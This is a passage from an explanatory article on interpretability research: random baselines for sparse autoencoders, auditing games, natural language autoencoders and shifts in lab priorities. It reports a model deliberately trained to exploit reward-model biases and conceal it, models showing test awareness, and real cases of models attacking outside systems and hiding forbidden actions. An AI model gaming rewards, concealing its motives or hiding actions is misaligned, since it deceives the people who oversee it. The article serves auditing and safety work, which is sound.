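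Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the dictionary instead. One version had fixed random feature directions and another had a fixed random encoder. A third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Restricted dictionaries | Fully trained |
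|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label scores | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps are a serious problem for anyone who uses these scores as proof that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. But the third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so it can capture much of the concept. Both random controls show that the usual scores are insufficient proof, but they don't show that every feature in a trained dictionary is meaningless.

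### Whether the summary describes the model

A group of features in a summary can reflect the model, the dictionary or the text used. If a similar group appears in a model with random weights, the text may be enough to explain it. If the group disappears when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed, it may depend on how the first dictionary happened to divide the activations. The strongest evidence that a group reflects the model comes from using the summary to predict the effects of interventions on the original model, then confirming those predictions.

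Cammarata objects to the usual approach because it trains a second model, such as an SAE, and then studies that model, usually ignoring the original. Summarising neurons instead would remove the second model as a source of error, but labels could still be vague and groups poorly chosen, so neuron summaries need most of the same checks.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. On that view, an investigator can say that a dictionary contains a group about deception and that changing the group alters the model's answers. The investigator can't conclude from the dictionary alone that the model has no other representation of deception, particularly if much of the activation is left in the error term.

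### Looking for a planted behaviour

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, ask someone else to find it, and check the answer against what they planted. In 2025, Marks and other researchers introduced an auditing game that works this way. The player investigates a model with a hidden motivation that causes dozens of odd behaviours, and wins by identifying the motivation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training of a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers and can have biases. The Haiku version was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 such biases. Further training then taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put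 chocolate in recipes and avoided recommending visits to a doctor. Its underlying motivation was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

In earlier experiments, some interpretability tools allowed auditors to win, but success depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditor with an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but it failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may partly be a way to search the training data, and may miss concepts that are rare in it. Both concerns apply to real audits, where an investigator may not know which data caused a problem or may lack access to it.

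### Describing activations in words

The same paper introduces natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary text instead of listing features. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser reads an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

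‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so the verbaliser learns to include it.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then added a penalty during the main training that helped keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. To check whether the descriptions hid information in a code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

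The researchers then gave AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different tools for the auditing game. They trained the NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the NLA found the hidden motivation 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

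The SAE didn't reliably improve the success rate, with or without access to the training data. It had features for some individual behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but agents didn't find a feature for the motivation behind them. Here, accurate labels didn't lead to the right explanation. The experiment is less direct evidence about grouped summaries, because it tested tools for inspecting activations rather than a map of the whole dictionary.

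The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motivation, so it already contained some information about the invented study. Its descriptions might have drawn on that information instead of on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motivation, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

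The NLA's success also depended on the setting. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general motivation. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the NLA did not help them further. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. Even in the favourable setting, at least 85% of audits failed.

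NLAs have also been useful outside the game. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

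### Errors in those descriptions

NLAs often invent details. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a poem about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Descriptions of a passage on Korean history got the subject right but cited a source the passage didn't mention. In a broader test, claims about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the writing got worse.

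Investigators can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's thoughts this way. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect evaluation awareness, they dealt with this problem by changing conditions in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious that it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned evaluation awareness more often when they steered the model towards it, and less often when they steered away. When they made test prompts more realistic, awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

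Anthropic reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers counted a conversation if a description from any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. The percentages therefore show which conditions increase test awareness, but not how often it occurs. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time, a kind of check that many label scores lack.

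NLAs also require a lot of computation. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE can process far more text, and its features are simple functions of the activation, which leaves less room for made-up details. The two methods work well together because an investigator can use an NLA to suggest an explanation, then test it with features, attribution graphs and interventions.

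### Anthropic's change in priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift towards this more practical kind of work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes model cognition at other levels of detail.

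One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have made good progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

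Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly, with experiments to measure progress.

These decisions make practical usefulness a more important test of feature summaries. They aren't evidence that the summaries are inaccurate, because they partly reflect urgent needs. A complete map of a dictionary now has to be judged against tools that let investigators answer their questions without one.

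### A checklist for published summaries

How strict to be depends on the purpose. A rough map may be good enough for browsing, while a claim that a model is safe needs positive answers to nearly all of these questions:

1. Do the authors report how much of the activation the dictionary fails to rebuild and how many features they left out of the groups?
2. Did they test the labels on passages about closely related subjects as well as random text?
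3. Did people, or a model unrelated to the one that wrote the labels, check a random sample?
4. Do they list the members that don't fit each label, along with the effects of those members?
5. If the groups form a hierarchy, are the parents meaningful, more general than their children and active when their children are?
6. Do the main groups reappear in a dictionary trained from another seed?
7. Do the results clearly beat the same procedure applied to a random model and to a dictionary with random directions?
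8. Did the authors predict the effects of interventions in advance, and compare the results with those for matched random groups?
9. Did investigators with the summary find out more than investigators who could only question the model, search its training data or use a simpler tool?
10. Do the authors report the failed investigations as well as the successful ones?
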